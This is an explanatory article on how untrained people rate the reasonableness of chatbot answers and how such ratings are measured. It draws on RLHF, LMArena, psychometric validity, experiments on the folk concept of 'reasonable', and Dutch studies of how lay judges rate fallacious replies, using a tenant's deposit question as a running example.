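# How lay people judge whether AI answers are reasonable, and how those judgements are measured

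## What is measured when people judge an answer reasonable

People often judge AI answers, usually without any training in the subject. Researchers and AI companies also collect such judgements by showing people an answer, asking whether it is reasonable, helpful or trustworthy, and recording a rating. A *lay judge* is a person who rates an answer without training in its subject or in the analysis of arguments. An *item* is what the judge sees and rates, such as a question with a chatbot's answer under it. How far researchers can rely on the ratings depends on what the judges thought they were rating, and a single item is enough to show that this is less obvious than it sounds.

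A tenant moved out six weeks ago and has received neither the deposit nor a letter from the landlord. The tenant asks a chatbot whether the landlord may keep the money. The chatbot answers that landlords have 30 days to send an itemised list of deductions, that this landlord missed the deadline and so lost the right to keep anything, and that the tenant should write to demand the full deposit. Suppose the law where the tenant lives gives landlords 45 days.

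The answer is incorrect, because six weeks is 42 days and the landlord still has three days left, but people could properly call it either reasonable or unreasonable. Many people would call it reasonable because it gives a rule, the facts seem to break that rule, the conclusion follows, and nothing looks odd to someone who doesn't know the local deadline. Someone else might call it unreasonable because a sensible adviser would first have asked where the tenant lives.

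The answer may not persuade the tenant, who may remember a burn in the carpet and find it hard to believe that the landlord can claim nothing for it, even without being able to point to a bad step in the reasoning. Asking whether the tenant prefers the answer makes sense only when there is a second answer to compare it with. The tenant would probably prefer this one to a bare "no", and would probably prefer a third answer that included a draft letter to this one. The tenant might well act on the answer even if unpersuaded, since sending a letter costs almost nothing. If the advice had been to sue, the same degree of trust might not have been enough.

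Argumentation researchers already make some of these distinctions. The most common taxonomy, according to *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), separates logical cogency, rhetorical effectiveness and dialectical reasonableness. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) defines all three for human raters. A cogent argument has acceptable premises that are relevant and sufficient for its conclusion, an effective one persuades by the way its author states it, and a reasonable one helps to settle the debate in which it occurs. This sense of "reasonable" is technical, and a lay judge who calls the deposit answer reasonable is mostly talking about its cogency.

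Lawyers use the word differently again. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, explain it through the legal distinction between a rule and a standard. A speed limit of 45 miles per hour is a rule, and anyone with a speedometer can apply it. "Reasonable care" is a standard, and applying it takes judgement about the circumstances. The deadline in the deposit case is a rule. But one of the questions that Patel and colleagues put to the public is how many hours' notice a landlord should reasonably give before entering a flat for repairs, and they treat it as having no uniquely correct number. So a conversation about one flat can contain a question on which "reasonable" and "correct" come apart, and another on which there may be no single correct answer to depart from. (What ordinary people have in mind when they use the word is an empirical matter.)

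### Where such ratings are used

The largest commercial use of these judgements is in training language models. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works: people compare pairs of responses or rate single ones, and developers train a separate "reward model" to predict those verdicts, then adjust the language model so that its responses score well with the reward model. Developers still use human ratings, but no longer rely on them alone. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) lists "reinforcement learning on human and synthetic reward signals" among the steps of the model's development. Errors in the ratings can carry over into the model. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), common errors include judging longer answers more helpful and preferring a fluent wrong answer. The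 deposit answer, which is fluent but wrong by fifteen days, may be an example of the second error.

Public comparisons of AI models use votes. On LMArena, a website also called Arena, visitors see two anonymous answers side by side and vote for the better one, declare a tie, or reject both. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model to calculate a strength score for each AI model from the votes, then ranks the models by score. If two models have strengths *a* and *b*, the estimated chance that a voter picks the first is e^a / (e^a + e^b), which is one half when the strengths are equal. Arena also extends the calculation to account for the style of the answers.

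Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, asked ten lay people to rate chatbot answers to medical questions for trustworthiness, ease of understanding and "actionability", roughly how far a reader could act on them. They worry that an incorrect answer may come with a persuasive rationale.

None of these raters were asked whether the answer is reasonable. Voters on Arena and most raters in RLHF report a preference, and the lay participants in the medical study reported trust. Findings about one kind of rating may well hold for another, but researchers have to show that they do. Human ratings of any kind are also becoming less common in academic research on text generation. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) found them in 51% of papers in 2020 and 43% in 2025.

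### Reliability and validity

A rating is *reliable* if it would come out the same again, and *valid* if it measures what its users claim it measures. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) states the standard view that high reliability is necessary for high validity but does not guarantee it.

Ratings of trivial material can be very unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater in a public dataset who scored the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the exchange, a user typed "Hello" and the model offered its help. It isn't clear what a stable opinion about that would be, which illustrates their point that people with no opinion still give a number when asked for one.

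They propose testing a judge's consistency by showing the same item again later, rewording it without changing its meaning, changing the order of presentation, or comparing the judge's responses across related items. A judge who found the deposit answer reasonable should still find it reasonable a week later, and also when "30 days" is changed to "one month".

A judge can pass all of these checks and still rate something other than what the researchers meant to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues use the word "helpful", which one judge may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Even if each judge is consistent, their average does not measure any single quality, and repeating the question will not reveal the problem. To find it, researchers have to interview judges about how they read the question, or test statistically whether the same question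 works differently in different groups.

Agreement between judges is different from the consistency of one judge, and low agreement does not always mean bad data. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* treats rating arguments as a subjective task on which people with different values and experiences will give conflicting answers. A former landlord and a tenant who once lost a deposit may disagree about the chatbot's advice without either being careless.

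No single test can show that a measure of an abstract quality like reasonableness is valid, because there are no true scores to check it against. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) therefore draws on several kinds of evidence used in the social sciences. *Face validity* is whether the measure looks sensible at first sight. *Content validity* is whether it covers the important parts of the concept. For example, a question about clarity alone would miss whether the landlord's supposed forfeit follows from the missed deadline. *Convergent validity* is whether the ratings resemble those from another, already validated measure of the same thing.

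*Discriminant validity* matters most for lay ratings. It means that the ratings do not simply track something other than reasonableness. The usual concern is that they track *surface features*, aspects of presentation such as length, formatting or tone, which can change while the reasoning stays the same. If adding a friendly opening line to the deposit answer raises its score as much as correcting a faulty inference does, the scale partly measures friendliness.

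Economists who survey people about what they would pay for something also test whether the stated values match real payments. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) applies this test to AI evaluation. In the tenant's case, the equivalent is checking whether people who tick "I would act on this" go on to send the letter.

A high approval rate shows little by itself about the quality of what was judged. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) used a language model to grade research reports, and five people with research experience then marked each grade, with the reasoning behind it, as "reasonable" or "unreasonable". They chose "reasonable" in 1,238 of 1,270 judgements (97.5%), which the paper counts as strong evidence that the grading is reliable. The grading may be reliable, but people who tick "reasonable" for anything that isn't absurd would produce the same figure as careful people looking at good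 grades. High agreement among the judges doesn't rule out such leniency, since people who nearly always give the same label will nearly always agree. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, names this kind of imbalance between labels as one of the things that affect estimates of reliability.

To tell the two cases apart, a study needs some flawed items and two separate measures. *Discrimination* is how well a judge's ratings separate sound items from flawed ones. *Response bias* is how readily the judge calls things reasonable, whatever their quality. Suppose judges rate ten answers about deposits, five sound and five flawed. A judge who approves all ten has accepted every sound answer but shows no discrimination. A judge who approves the five sound answers and one flawed answer discriminates well.

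*Calibration* is the agreement between how sure judges are and how often they are right. When well-calibrated judges say they are 80% sure, they are right about eight times in ten.

### The steps of a study

A researcher who wants to know how well people can judge answers like the one about the deposit has to start by deciding what to ask them. Wallach and colleagues recommend turning the loose everyday concept into an explicit definition before designing an instrument such as a form or a set of instructions. For reasonableness, the definition might be that the reasons support the conclusion and that the answer deals with the obvious exceptions. Without an explicit definition, each judge has to supply their own. Wallach and colleagues point to two benchmarks for stereotypes whose crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

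Wording the question plainly does not ensure that judges agree. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) describes an earlier project in which people picked the argument they would recommend that a friend use in a speech. Their agreement averaged 0.12, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Detailed instructions carry a different risk, because a judge who has studied four pages of definitions and examples is no longer giving a lay judgement.

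To test discrimination, the researcher needs both sound and flawed answers. Each flawed answer needs a *matched control*, a sound version that is as similar as possible apart from the flaw. If the flawed version is also shorter, the researcher can't tell whether the judges noticed the flaw or the length. If every answer contains an argument about deadlines, the judges will soon work out what the study is about, so researchers mix in *filler items* that they do not analyse. The answers also have to represent the kind the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, so thirty answers about deposits under one state's law are weak evidence about chatbot advice in general.

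The choice of scale can affect the results. Raters in *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* had five points from "very low" to "very high", plus a "cannot judge" option. Ghafouri and colleagues note, from survey research, that the spread of responses shifts dramatically when people are allowed to say they don't know. The format can even reverse a verdict, because people sometimes choose answer A over answer B in a direct comparison and then give B the higher score.

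Patel and colleagues recruited 500 people through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. Participants took an average of 6 minutes and 41 seconds to answer 25 questions and a short demographic questionnaire, or about 16 seconds a question. That is enough time for a quick estimate of a reasonable notice period, but it would not be enough to read a long answer about deposit law and check its steps.

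Studies also need to define "lay" carefully. The ten lay participants in Afolabi and colleagues' study had no medical qualification, but their average age was about 25, nine lived in Europe, and half were studying for a bachelor's degree. A broader group will still vary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and that the same person may rate differently when tired.

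An average rating can hide disagreement. A mean of 3 on a five-point scale may come from judges who all found the answer middling, or from two camps who gave it 1 and 5. A few huge numbers can also dominate a mean, so Patel and colleagues removed, for each question, any value that fell outside the middle half of the responses by more than 1.5 times the width of that half (the interquartile range). This procedure is standard, but it considers only how far a value is from the others. It would remove the response of someone who typed 5,000 hours of notice by accident, and it might also remove that of someone who sincerely thinks a tenant deserves a week's notice. Discarding items on which judges disagree has a similar drawback, because it excludes genuinely complex cases, as Ghafouri and colleagues warn.

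Last, the researcher compares the ratings with an *expert standard*, which is either the verdict of qualified people or a verified answer. For the deposit, that could be a housing lawyer's verdict or the text of the statute for the right jurisdiction. Experts can disagree, and Wallach and colleagues caution that commonly used labels may not have been sufficiently validated. Where there is no single correct answer, as with the notice period, the researcher can only compare the spread of lay opinions with the spread of expert opinions.

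Comparing lay judges with experts also requires both groups to answer the same question. In the medical study, physicians rated accuracy, logical consistency, completeness, urgency and potential harm, while lay participants rated trust, ease and actionability, so a gap between the groups could come from who was asked or from what they were asked. Similarly, if a lay judge says the answer about the deposit is reasonable and a lawyer says it is incorrect, they have not yet disagreed, because they judged different things.

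## What ordinary people mean by “reasonable”

Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether reasonable conduct is what people usually do or what they ought to do. This matters in practice because lay jurors in American courts often have to decide whether somebody behaved reasonably, and judges explain the word to them only briefly. In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia (2018) reports what he describes as the first experiments on the subject, which he ran to learn how jurors are likely to understand the word. He and later researchers asked about quantities and conduct, such as a landlord's notice or a company's choice of trucks, but not about chatbots' answers, so applying their results to ratings of AI takes some extrapolation.

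### Between the average and the ideal

Tobia recruited 217 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them about thirteen quantities that come up in legal disputes. One group estimated the average quantity, another the ideal, and a third the reasonable. A fourth group estimated the "legally reasonable" quantity after reading a passage that asked them to imagine themselves on a jury. Each person belonged to only one group, so nobody could deliberately place the reasonable number between an average and an ideal they had just given.

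If "reasonable" meant "average", the reasonable estimates should scatter around the average ones. If it meant "ideal", they should scatter around the ideal ones. If people take both into account, the reasonable estimates should usually fall between the two.

One of the thirteen quantities was the landlord's notice period before repairs, which researchers have since also asked language models about. The mean estimate was 28.08 hours for the average notice and 35.47 hours for the ideal. The mean reasonable notice was 32.41 hours, about 59% of the way from the average to the ideal. People who imagined themselves on a jury gave 30.93 hours, about 39% of the way.

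| Quantity (group means) | Average | Reasonable | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of notice before a landlord enters | 28.08 | 32.41 | 35.47 |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 17.13 | 11.02 | 6.92 |
| Interest rate on a loan (%) | 9.18 | 4.82 | 3.26 |
| Hours to reflect on a risky business offer | 17.81 | 35.46 | 32.33 |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety (%) | 12.80 | 31.55 | 22.17 |

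The reasonable mean fell between the other two for eleven of the thirteen quantities. In the two exceptions, shown in the last two rows of the table, it was higher than the ideal. This is odd on any theory and may only reflect noisy estimates. Tobia had found much the same pattern with twenty everyday quantities, such as hours of television watched in a day and lies told in a week. The reasonable mean fell in between for seventeen of them, and for eighteen when participants imagined a legal setting.

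He concludes that reasonableness is a *hybrid* concept, partly about what is common and partly about what is good. To test this further, he compared statistical models that predict the reasonable number from the average, the ideal, or both. For the everyday quantities, and for the legal ones with the jury passage, the evidence favoured the model using both by more than 1,000 to 1. For the legal quantities without the jury passage, it favoured that model over the ideal alone by only 2.22 to 1, so it is hard to tell whether people were using the average in that condition.

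Tobia considers a rival explanation, that people think only about ideals but choose a middle value because they know others' ideals differ. He replies that the reasonable number would then be above the ideal as often as below it, whereas it tends to be on the side nearer the average. He writes that this was true of all thirteen legal quantities without the jury passage. His published means show it for only eleven, with the other two on the opposite side of the ideal from the average, and he seems to have swapped two counts. Eleven out of thirteen is still well over half, but it misses the strict significance threshold he had set.

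Group means also cannot rule out that some people judge by what is usual and others by what should happen. Suppose half of the people asked about reasonable notice think of what landlords usually do and answer 28 hours, while the other half think of what landlords should do and answer 35. The mean is 31.5 hours, even though no individual's answer combined the two standards.

### Common practice and cost

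Tobia recorded what people believed to be average but didn't try to change those beliefs. Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, tried to change them in four experiments with 99, 111, 60 and 53 residents of the United States. Participants played jurors in short negligence cases. In one case, a man suffers burns in a road accident that a transport company could have prevented by buying chemical trucks with reinforced sides.

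In the first two experiments, Jaeger told participants whether 90% or 10% of those in the defendant's position would have taken the precaution, and whether it was worth its cost. The reinforced trucks would have saved society an expected $50,000, and they cost either $25,000 or $75,000 more than the trucks the company bought. On an influential economic theory of negligence, only the comparison between cost and expected savings should matter. Under the theory's *Hand formula*, omitting a precaution is negligent when its burden *B* is less than the probability of injury *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*, or *B* < *P* × *L*.

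Participants gave a verdict and said how confident they were, and Jaeger combined the two into a 21-point scale of perceived negligence. In the first experiment the mean was 15.25 when 90% of others would have taken the precaution and 10.27 when 10% would have, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. Whether the precaution was worth its cost made no significant difference (13.31 against 12.20). Jaeger then tested a much larger contrast, in which the precaution cost either a ninth of the expected harm or nine times as much, and again found no effect.

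Across all four experiments, participants found the defendant negligent in 77.3% of cases when 90% of others would have been more careful, and in 50.5% when 10% would have been. The effect ranged from 0.37 to 0.67 standard deviations. When Jaeger varied the share of careful people in five steps from 0% to 90%, perceived negligence rose fairly steadily, with no clear jump at the halfway mark. People seem to treat common practice as one consideration among several, rather than assuming that whatever most people do is reasonable.

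The individual verdicts also suggest this. Only 19 of the 99 participants in the first experiment always followed common practice, and only 5 always followed cost. When both facts were in the defendant's favour, 42% still found the defendant negligent.

*The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a defender of the economic theory might object to the jury instruction Jaeger's participants read. It defined negligence as a lack of "ordinary care" and mentioned an "ordinarily prudent" person, which may have pushed them towards common practice. The reply is that real jury instructions use this language and rarely, if ever, give the Hand formula. That is a good defence if the aim is to predict juries, but a weaker one if the aim is to learn what "reasonable" means by itself, especially as Jaeger asked for verdicts of negligence and not for ratings of reasonableness.

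People can also learn to apply the word differently. When Jaeger tried out his materials on a small class of law and economics students, almost all of them used the economic standard. So a lay judge and a trained one may agree on all the facts and still give different ratings of reasonableness.

### Reasonable and rational

A person who looks after their own interests efficiently might be called rational, but it is less clear that they would be called reasonable. *Folk standards of sound judgment* (Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues, 2020) examined this difference in a long series of studies. In one, 239 people wrote down the first three words that came to mind for someone who behaves rationally and for someone who behaves reasonably. The descriptions overlapped a good deal, and each word was among the most frequent descriptions of the other. But participants more often described rational people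 as logical and analytical, and reasonable people as honest, kind and fair. In another study, 241 people expected a rational person to search for the best option and a reasonable person to be more willing to accept one that was good enough.

The same difference appears when people predict behaviour. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how much of $10 to share with a stranger, who has no say. Participants expected a reasonable player to share 7% to 20% more than a rational one. The size of the effect varied a lot across three experiments. Partial eta squared, the proportion of variation in the answers associated with whether the player was called "reasonable" or "rational" once other factors are set aside, ranged from 0.027 to 0.280.

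The choice of word also slightly affected people's own behaviour. In an experiment with 1,116 people, those who had just recalled a reasonable action of their own offered $4.28 on average, compared with $3.96 for those who had recalled a rational one.

Grossmann and colleagues also used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Of 387 participants, 303 expected a reasonable player to cooperate, and 190 expected a rational player to. But when a player cooperated, was betrayed, and then stopped cooperating, participants thought this was reasonable but not kind. They seem to have expected a reasonable person to consider others without letting others take advantage of them.

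The researchers repeated the word-association task and the Dictator Game in Pakistan with bank staff, street merchants and villagers who relied mostly on barter. They found the same differences overall, though among the bank staff the gap in expected sharing could have been due to chance.

Grossmann and colleagues also analysed news articles and found that writers were 3.84 times more likely to put "a" before phrases like "reasonable decision" than before the equivalent phrases with "rational". They take this to mean that several different decisions can be reasonable at once. If so, a lay judge who calls the chatbot's advice about the deposit reasonable need not think it's the right advice, or even the best available. The judge could also find advice to wait another week reasonable.

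### Does the word mainly express approval?

Baumgartner and Kneer (2023), in *The meaning of ‘reasonable’*, studied the question by looking at how people write. They distinguish words that describe, such as "yellow", from words that evaluate as part of their meaning, such as "good" or "brave". Words like "rainy" fall in between, because they describe something but often have good or bad associations. A farmer in a drought can call a day "rainy" and be pleased about it without misusing the word.

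Baumgartner and Kneer trained a statistical classifier on adjectives that people join together to find out which kind of word "reasonable" is. The classifier uses the spread of positive and negative feeling among the adjectives that accompany a word. In comments on Reddit, a discussion website, it classed 53% of uses of "reasonable" as evaluative, 30% as having good or bad associations, and 17% as purely descriptive. Baumgartner and Kneer conclude that the word is mainly evaluative, which they say counts against the hybrid account, at least in the form they could test.

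Tobia and colleagues read the same percentages as a sign that usage varies, with some uses describing and others evaluating. But comments in which some people describe and others evaluate don't show that a single judgement draws on both the average and the ideal, as the hybrid account holds.

A better defence is that the two studies asked different questions. Someone who calls 32 hours' notice reasonable is probably approving of it, so the classifier would be right to count the remark as evaluative. But the person may have arrived at 32 partly by thinking about what landlords usually do. The corpus results are therefore good evidence that calling an answer reasonable usually expresses approval, but much weaker evidence about what the approval is based on.

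### What happens afterwards

Kneer (2022), as summarised by Baumgartner and Kneer, found that people's judgements of whether a decision was reasonable depend strongly on whether it turned out well or badly, even though the outcome changes neither the average nor the ideal amount of care. Tobia and colleagues describe an older experiment in which mock jurors assessed therapists who had to judge how dangerous a patient was. The jurors rated the therapists' actions as less reasonable when they learned that the patient had later become violent. In that case, 24% found the therapist negligent, compared with 6% when they learned that there had been no violence and 9% when they heard nothing about the outcome.

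Psychologists have usually called this a bias, since the therapist could not have known the outcome. Kneer argues that it probably isn't one, and that sensitivity to outcomes may be part of the ordinary concept of reasonableness. Tobia and colleagues answer that outcomes also change judgements of responsibility, liability and knowledge, so the effect is weak evidence about reasonableness in particular. They may be right, but researchers who collect ratings have the same problem either way. Judges who learn that the tenant followed the chatbot's advice and got the deposit back may well rate the answer higher than judges who learn that the landlord sued, even though the answer is identical.

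### What other countries share

Most of this evidence comes from English speakers in the United States. For their 2025 article, Tobia and colleagues asked 2,351 people in Brazil, Colombia, Germany, India, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United States about the thirty-three everyday and legal quantities. Separate groups estimated the average, ideal or legally reasonable amount.

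The amounts varied widely between countries. The median reasonable notice before a landlord enters was 48 hours in Germany and 24 in the United States. For loud events at a football field near a quiet neighbourhood, the median was 20 a year in Italy and 10 in the United States. But in both countries the reasonable number of events lay between the average (30 in Italy, 12 in the United States) and the ideal (12 in Italy, 6 in the United States). The reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal for 85% to 100% of the questions in every national sample except India's, and for 85% in a separate group of 53 Polish legal experts.

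These percentages are generous because they count ties as successes for the hybrid account. In the American sample, for example, the average, reasonable and ideal notice were all 24 hours, which would fit any of the theories. Without ties, the figure falls from 100% to 48.5% for Lithuania and from 30% to zero for India. It remains above half in the other countries.

The Indian results were unusual in other ways. For instance, participants gave a higher figure for the ideal share of pupils who are bullied than for the average share, which suggests that some of them misunderstood the task. Tobia and colleagues also warn against reading the differences in amounts as differences in national attitudes, because they recruited people in different ways across countries and some translations contained errors. The Lithuanian participants, recruited by word of mouth, had an average age of 19.8, while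 the Dutch participants, recruited from a commercial panel, averaged 45.8.

Fairly good evidence supports the shared pattern in several countries, most of them European. The pattern concerns the phrase "legally reasonable", because no group in the study estimated the plain "reasonable" amount.

### Wording the question

When the only question on a form is "How reasonable is this answer?", judges have to decide for themselves which of these things to rate. In the deposit case, a judge who has often heard of 30-day deadlines may find the answer reasonable because it's what people usually say. Another may approve of it because they think landlords should return deposits promptly, or disapprove because they think it treats the landlord harshly for being a few days late. A third may check whether a missed deadline really means that the landlord loses the right to keep anything. All three could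 choose 4 out of 5, although the first is rating how typical the answer is, the second whether it is morally right, and the third whether it is sound.

The wording of a question should make clear which sense of “reasonable” is meant. “Is this what most advisers would tell the tenant?” is about typicality, “Would it be fair to both sides to act on this advice?” is about moral approval, and “Do the reasons given support the conclusion?” is about soundness. The last comes closest to what most researchers want to know about an AI system's reasoning. Other considerations may still influence the answers, since politeness, for example, can affect how people rate an argument.

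A researcher who has collected ratings by asking only whether an answer is reasonable could use Tobia's design to find out what those ratings measured. New groups of judges would rate the same answers, one group for typicality, one for fairness and one for soundness. If the original ratings correlate more strongly with the fairness ratings than with the soundness ratings, they are poor evidence about the quality of the reasoning.

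## Comparing flawed answers with matched sound ones

A rating means little by itself, even when the question asks plainly whether the reasons support the conclusion. Suppose the chatbot in the deposit case had given the correct deadline of 45 days, but had still told the tenant that after six weeks, which is only 42 days, the landlord had missed it and must return everything. Suppose also that lay judges gave this answer an average of 4.9 on a scale from 1 ("very unreasonable") to 7 ("very reasonable"). They may have missed the mistake, or they may have noticed it and taken a point off the 6 they give most answers.

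A matched control can separate these possibilities. If the tenant has waited seven weeks (49 days), the same answer with "seven" in place of "six" is sound, and it has the same length, tone and conclusion. Suppose the researcher also writes a polished version of each answer, with a sympathetic opening and tidy headings, and collects these invented mean ratings:

| | Plain | Polished | Effect of polish |
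|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (seven weeks) | 5.2 | 5.8 | 0.6 |
| Flawed (six weeks) | 3.4 | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| Sound–flawed difference | 1.8 | 0.9 | |

The *sound–flawed difference* is the mean rating of the sound answers minus the mean rating of their flawed counterparts. It is 5.2 − 3.4 = 1.8 points for the plain answers and 5.8 − 4.9 = 0.9 points for the polished ones. So the judges marked down the polished flawed answers half as much as the plain ones.

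Polish raised the sound answer by 0.6 points and the flawed answer by 1.5. The *interaction* is the amount by which one effect depends on the other, here 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9, or equally 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. If polish had added 0.6 to both answers, the judges would have become more generous without getting any worse at telling the answers apart. In this example it also weakened their discrimination. (The subtraction assumes that a point is worth the same all along the scale, and an answer that already scores 5.2 has less room to rise.)

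Testing only two of the four answers could have badly misled a researcher. The plain sound answer scored just 0.3 higher than the polished flawed one, which would suggest that the judges hardly noticed the mistake. The polished sound answer scored 2.4 higher than the plain flawed one, which would make the same judges look very discerning.

### Experiments with short dialogues

Argumentation researchers in Amsterdam spent about fifteen years on experiments that compare flawed and sound moves in this way. In *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness*, van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2009) examined whether ordinary people share the norms of *pragma-dialectics*, a theory that treats argument as a procedure for resolving a difference of opinion. The theory sets out rules for the procedure and defines a *fallacy* as a move that breaks one of them. Under its "freedom rule", neither side may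 prevent the other from putting forward a view or doubting one.

A personal attack breaks this rule when the speaker uses it to get rid of an opponent instead of answering them. In a *direct attack*, one person says that Fords drive better, and the other replies that the first knows nothing about cars. In an *indirect attack*, a researcher questions whether smoking causes lung cancer, and a colleague replies that the tobacco industry sponsors the researcher's work. In a *tu quoque* (Latin for "you too"), someone criticises a colleague's statistics and is told that his own are no better.

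For the first experiment, a specialist who did not know the hypotheses wrote 48 short dialogues, twelve with each type of attack and twelve with sound replies. In every dialogue, speaker A gives a view and a reason for it, and speaker B replies. The sound replies are sharp but relevant. For example, when A claims to be a great driver who should have the car, B answers that A has borrowed it twice and damaged it both times. The sound replies also open as scornfully as the attacks, with phrases such as "No one believes that", so that tone alone would not distinguish the two. Three experts in the theory then classified the dialogues independently and agreed on all 48.

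The dialogues came in blocks of sixteen, set at the breakfast table, in a political debate or in a scientific discussion. Each block had four dialogues of each kind, so that no result depended on a single example. The judges were 92 Dutch secondary-school pupils, most of them 16 or 17, who had never studied argumentation. They rated how reasonable B's reply was from 1 to 7. The instructions did not define "reasonable". They told the pupils to assume that both speakers were telling the truth, because not knowing this had confused participants in a pilot study. Pupils received the blocks in different orders, which made no detectable difference.

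Zenker (2010), in *Why Study The Overlap Between “Ought” And “Is” Anyways?*, describes the usual precautions across the project, including filler items and random order, and gives 50 as a typical sample size.

In the first experiment, the sound replies averaged 5.29 and the attacks 3.75, a sound–flawed difference of 1.54 points. Measured against the same sound replies, the difference was 2.38 for direct attacks, 1.39 for indirect attacks and 0.84 for tu quoque. The ratings of the attacks also depended on the setting:

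| Mean rating | Breakfast table | Political debate | Scientific discussion | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | 3.29 | 2.89 | 2.57 | 2.91 |
| Indirect attack | 4.08 | 4.19 | 3.43 | 3.90 |
| Tu quoque | 4.92 | 4.77 | 3.66 | 4.45 |

The pupils rated tu quoque lower than a sound reply. Without the sound dialogues, a researcher would probably have concluded that they saw nothing wrong with it, since its overall mean of 4.45 is on the reasonable side of the midpoint. The pupils also judged some breaches of the same rule more harshly than others. In the scientific setting, a direct attack scored 2.57 and a tu quoque 3.66.

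The main result has held up with other judges. Seventeen managers at a Dutch bank, with an average age of 38, gave the sound replies 5.44 and the attacks 3.08. *The Conventional Validity Of The Pragma-Dialectical Freedom Rule* (2002) reports a Spanish replication in which 47 participants gave the sound replies 4.97 and the attacks 3.54. The effect of the setting was less consistent. The Spanish participants were most lenient towards attacks in political debates (4.27), and almost as strict at the breakfast table (3.27) as in science (3.07).

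People's ratings of a bad argument also depend on the view it defends. Zenker reports that participants were more lenient towards a fallacy when they already agreed with the standpoint it supported. De Angelis (2012) reports in *The Conventional Validity of Pragma-Dialectical Theory* that the plausibility of what a speaker says changed the ratings of fallacies but didn't remove the gap between fallacious and sound moves. A tenant who is sure that landlords cheat may therefore forgive the arithmetic in the six-week answer because they already believe its conclusion.

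### Rudeness as a rival explanation

Personal attacks are rude as well as fallacious, so the pupils may simply have been penalising rudeness. That would also explain why they rated direct attacks lowest and tu quoque highest. Van Eemeren and colleagues tried to rule this out in four ways.

Pupils were strictest in science, where the attacks averaged 3.22, compared with 3.94 in politics and 4.09 at breakfast. This suggests they cared more about argument than manners, since a concern mainly for manners should have made them equally strict in the two formal settings, science and politics, and more lenient at breakfast. However, the pupils had been told in the instructions that what matters in a scientific discussion is who is right. De Angelis points out that such instructions may have shaped what participants expected, which may partly explain why the pupils were strictest in science.

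In another test, researchers asked 24 pupils to explain some of their ratings in writing, for a total of 288 explanations. The pupils left 16 blank, and another 102 fitted none of the categories, for example because a pupil suspected that something was wrong but couldn't say what. Of the remaining 170, 86% concerned the quality of the argument, which is about half of the 288 requested, and 11% concerned politeness. In Spain, politeness accounted for 33% of the explanations that could be interpreted.

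The third test compared fallacious personal attacks with legitimate ones. In one legitimate attack, A calls B untrustworthy, B asks why, and A replies that B promised to keep a secret that the whole neighbourhood now knows. Forty-seven students rated legitimate direct attacks 5.08 on average and fallacious ones 3.08. Legitimate tu quoque attacks averaged 4.97 and fallacious ones 4.15.

These are large differences between dialogues that all contain an attack, but van Eemeren and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the matching. The students rated only the last turn, which contains the insult in the fallacious dialogues. In the legitimate ones, the insult comes at the beginning and the last turn gives the evidence for it. The students may therefore still have been comparing a rude remark with a more civil one.

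Finally, 66 students rated the reasonableness and politeness of each reply, along with its relevance and persuasiveness, which were included to disguise the study's purpose. The sound replies scored higher than the attacks on both reasonableness (5.09 against 4.04) and politeness (4.34 against 3.65), so the scornful openings had not made the two kinds equally rude. Van Eemeren and colleagues then used *analysis of covariance* to estimate how much of the difference in reasonableness would remain if the replies had been equally polite. They measured this difference as the share of variation in ratings associated with whether a reply was sound or an attack, leaving aside general differences between judges. The share fell from 0.33 to 0.03 for direct attacks, from 0.13 to 0.05 for indirect attacks, and from 0.07 to 0.03 for tu quoque. The tu quoque effect was no longer statistically significant.

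Van Eemeren and colleagues conclude that considerations of argument still outweigh politeness. That conclusion is difficult to reconcile with the result for direct attacks, where adjusting for politeness removed about nine-tenths of the effect. However, the adjustment may remove too much. A student may call a reply impolite because it dodges the question, and the adjustment then counts part of the response to the flaw as a response to rudeness. The adjusted analysis also used only 18 of the dialogues, because of computational problems. Together, the four tests make it likely that the judges responded to both the argument and the rudeness, but they don't establish how much each contributed.

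### What a low rating shows

De Angelis argues that removing the influence of politeness would not be enough, since people can reject a move for many other reasons. In one dialogue, a child asks for more pocket money because friends get more, and the parent threatens to box the child's ears. A judge may find the threat unreasonable because hitting children is wrong, without considering the child's right to put forward a view. In another, a student whose research is too weak for a degree pleads that the family already has invitations to the ceremony. A judge may reject the plea as irrelevant, whereas under the theory it is unreasonable because it puts pressure on the other person. Low ratings in such cases are compatible with the theory's rules but don't show that people follow those rules.

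Van Eemeren and colleagues reply that their theory clearly defines reasonableness and that they set out to test that meaning. De Angelis answers that a clear definition does not matter if the participants meant something else by the word. This seems right, especially as the instructions did not define the word. The pupils' explanations also support him. Of the 170 that could be interpreted, only 66 described something like a breach of the rule, while 64 simply called the reply irrelevant.

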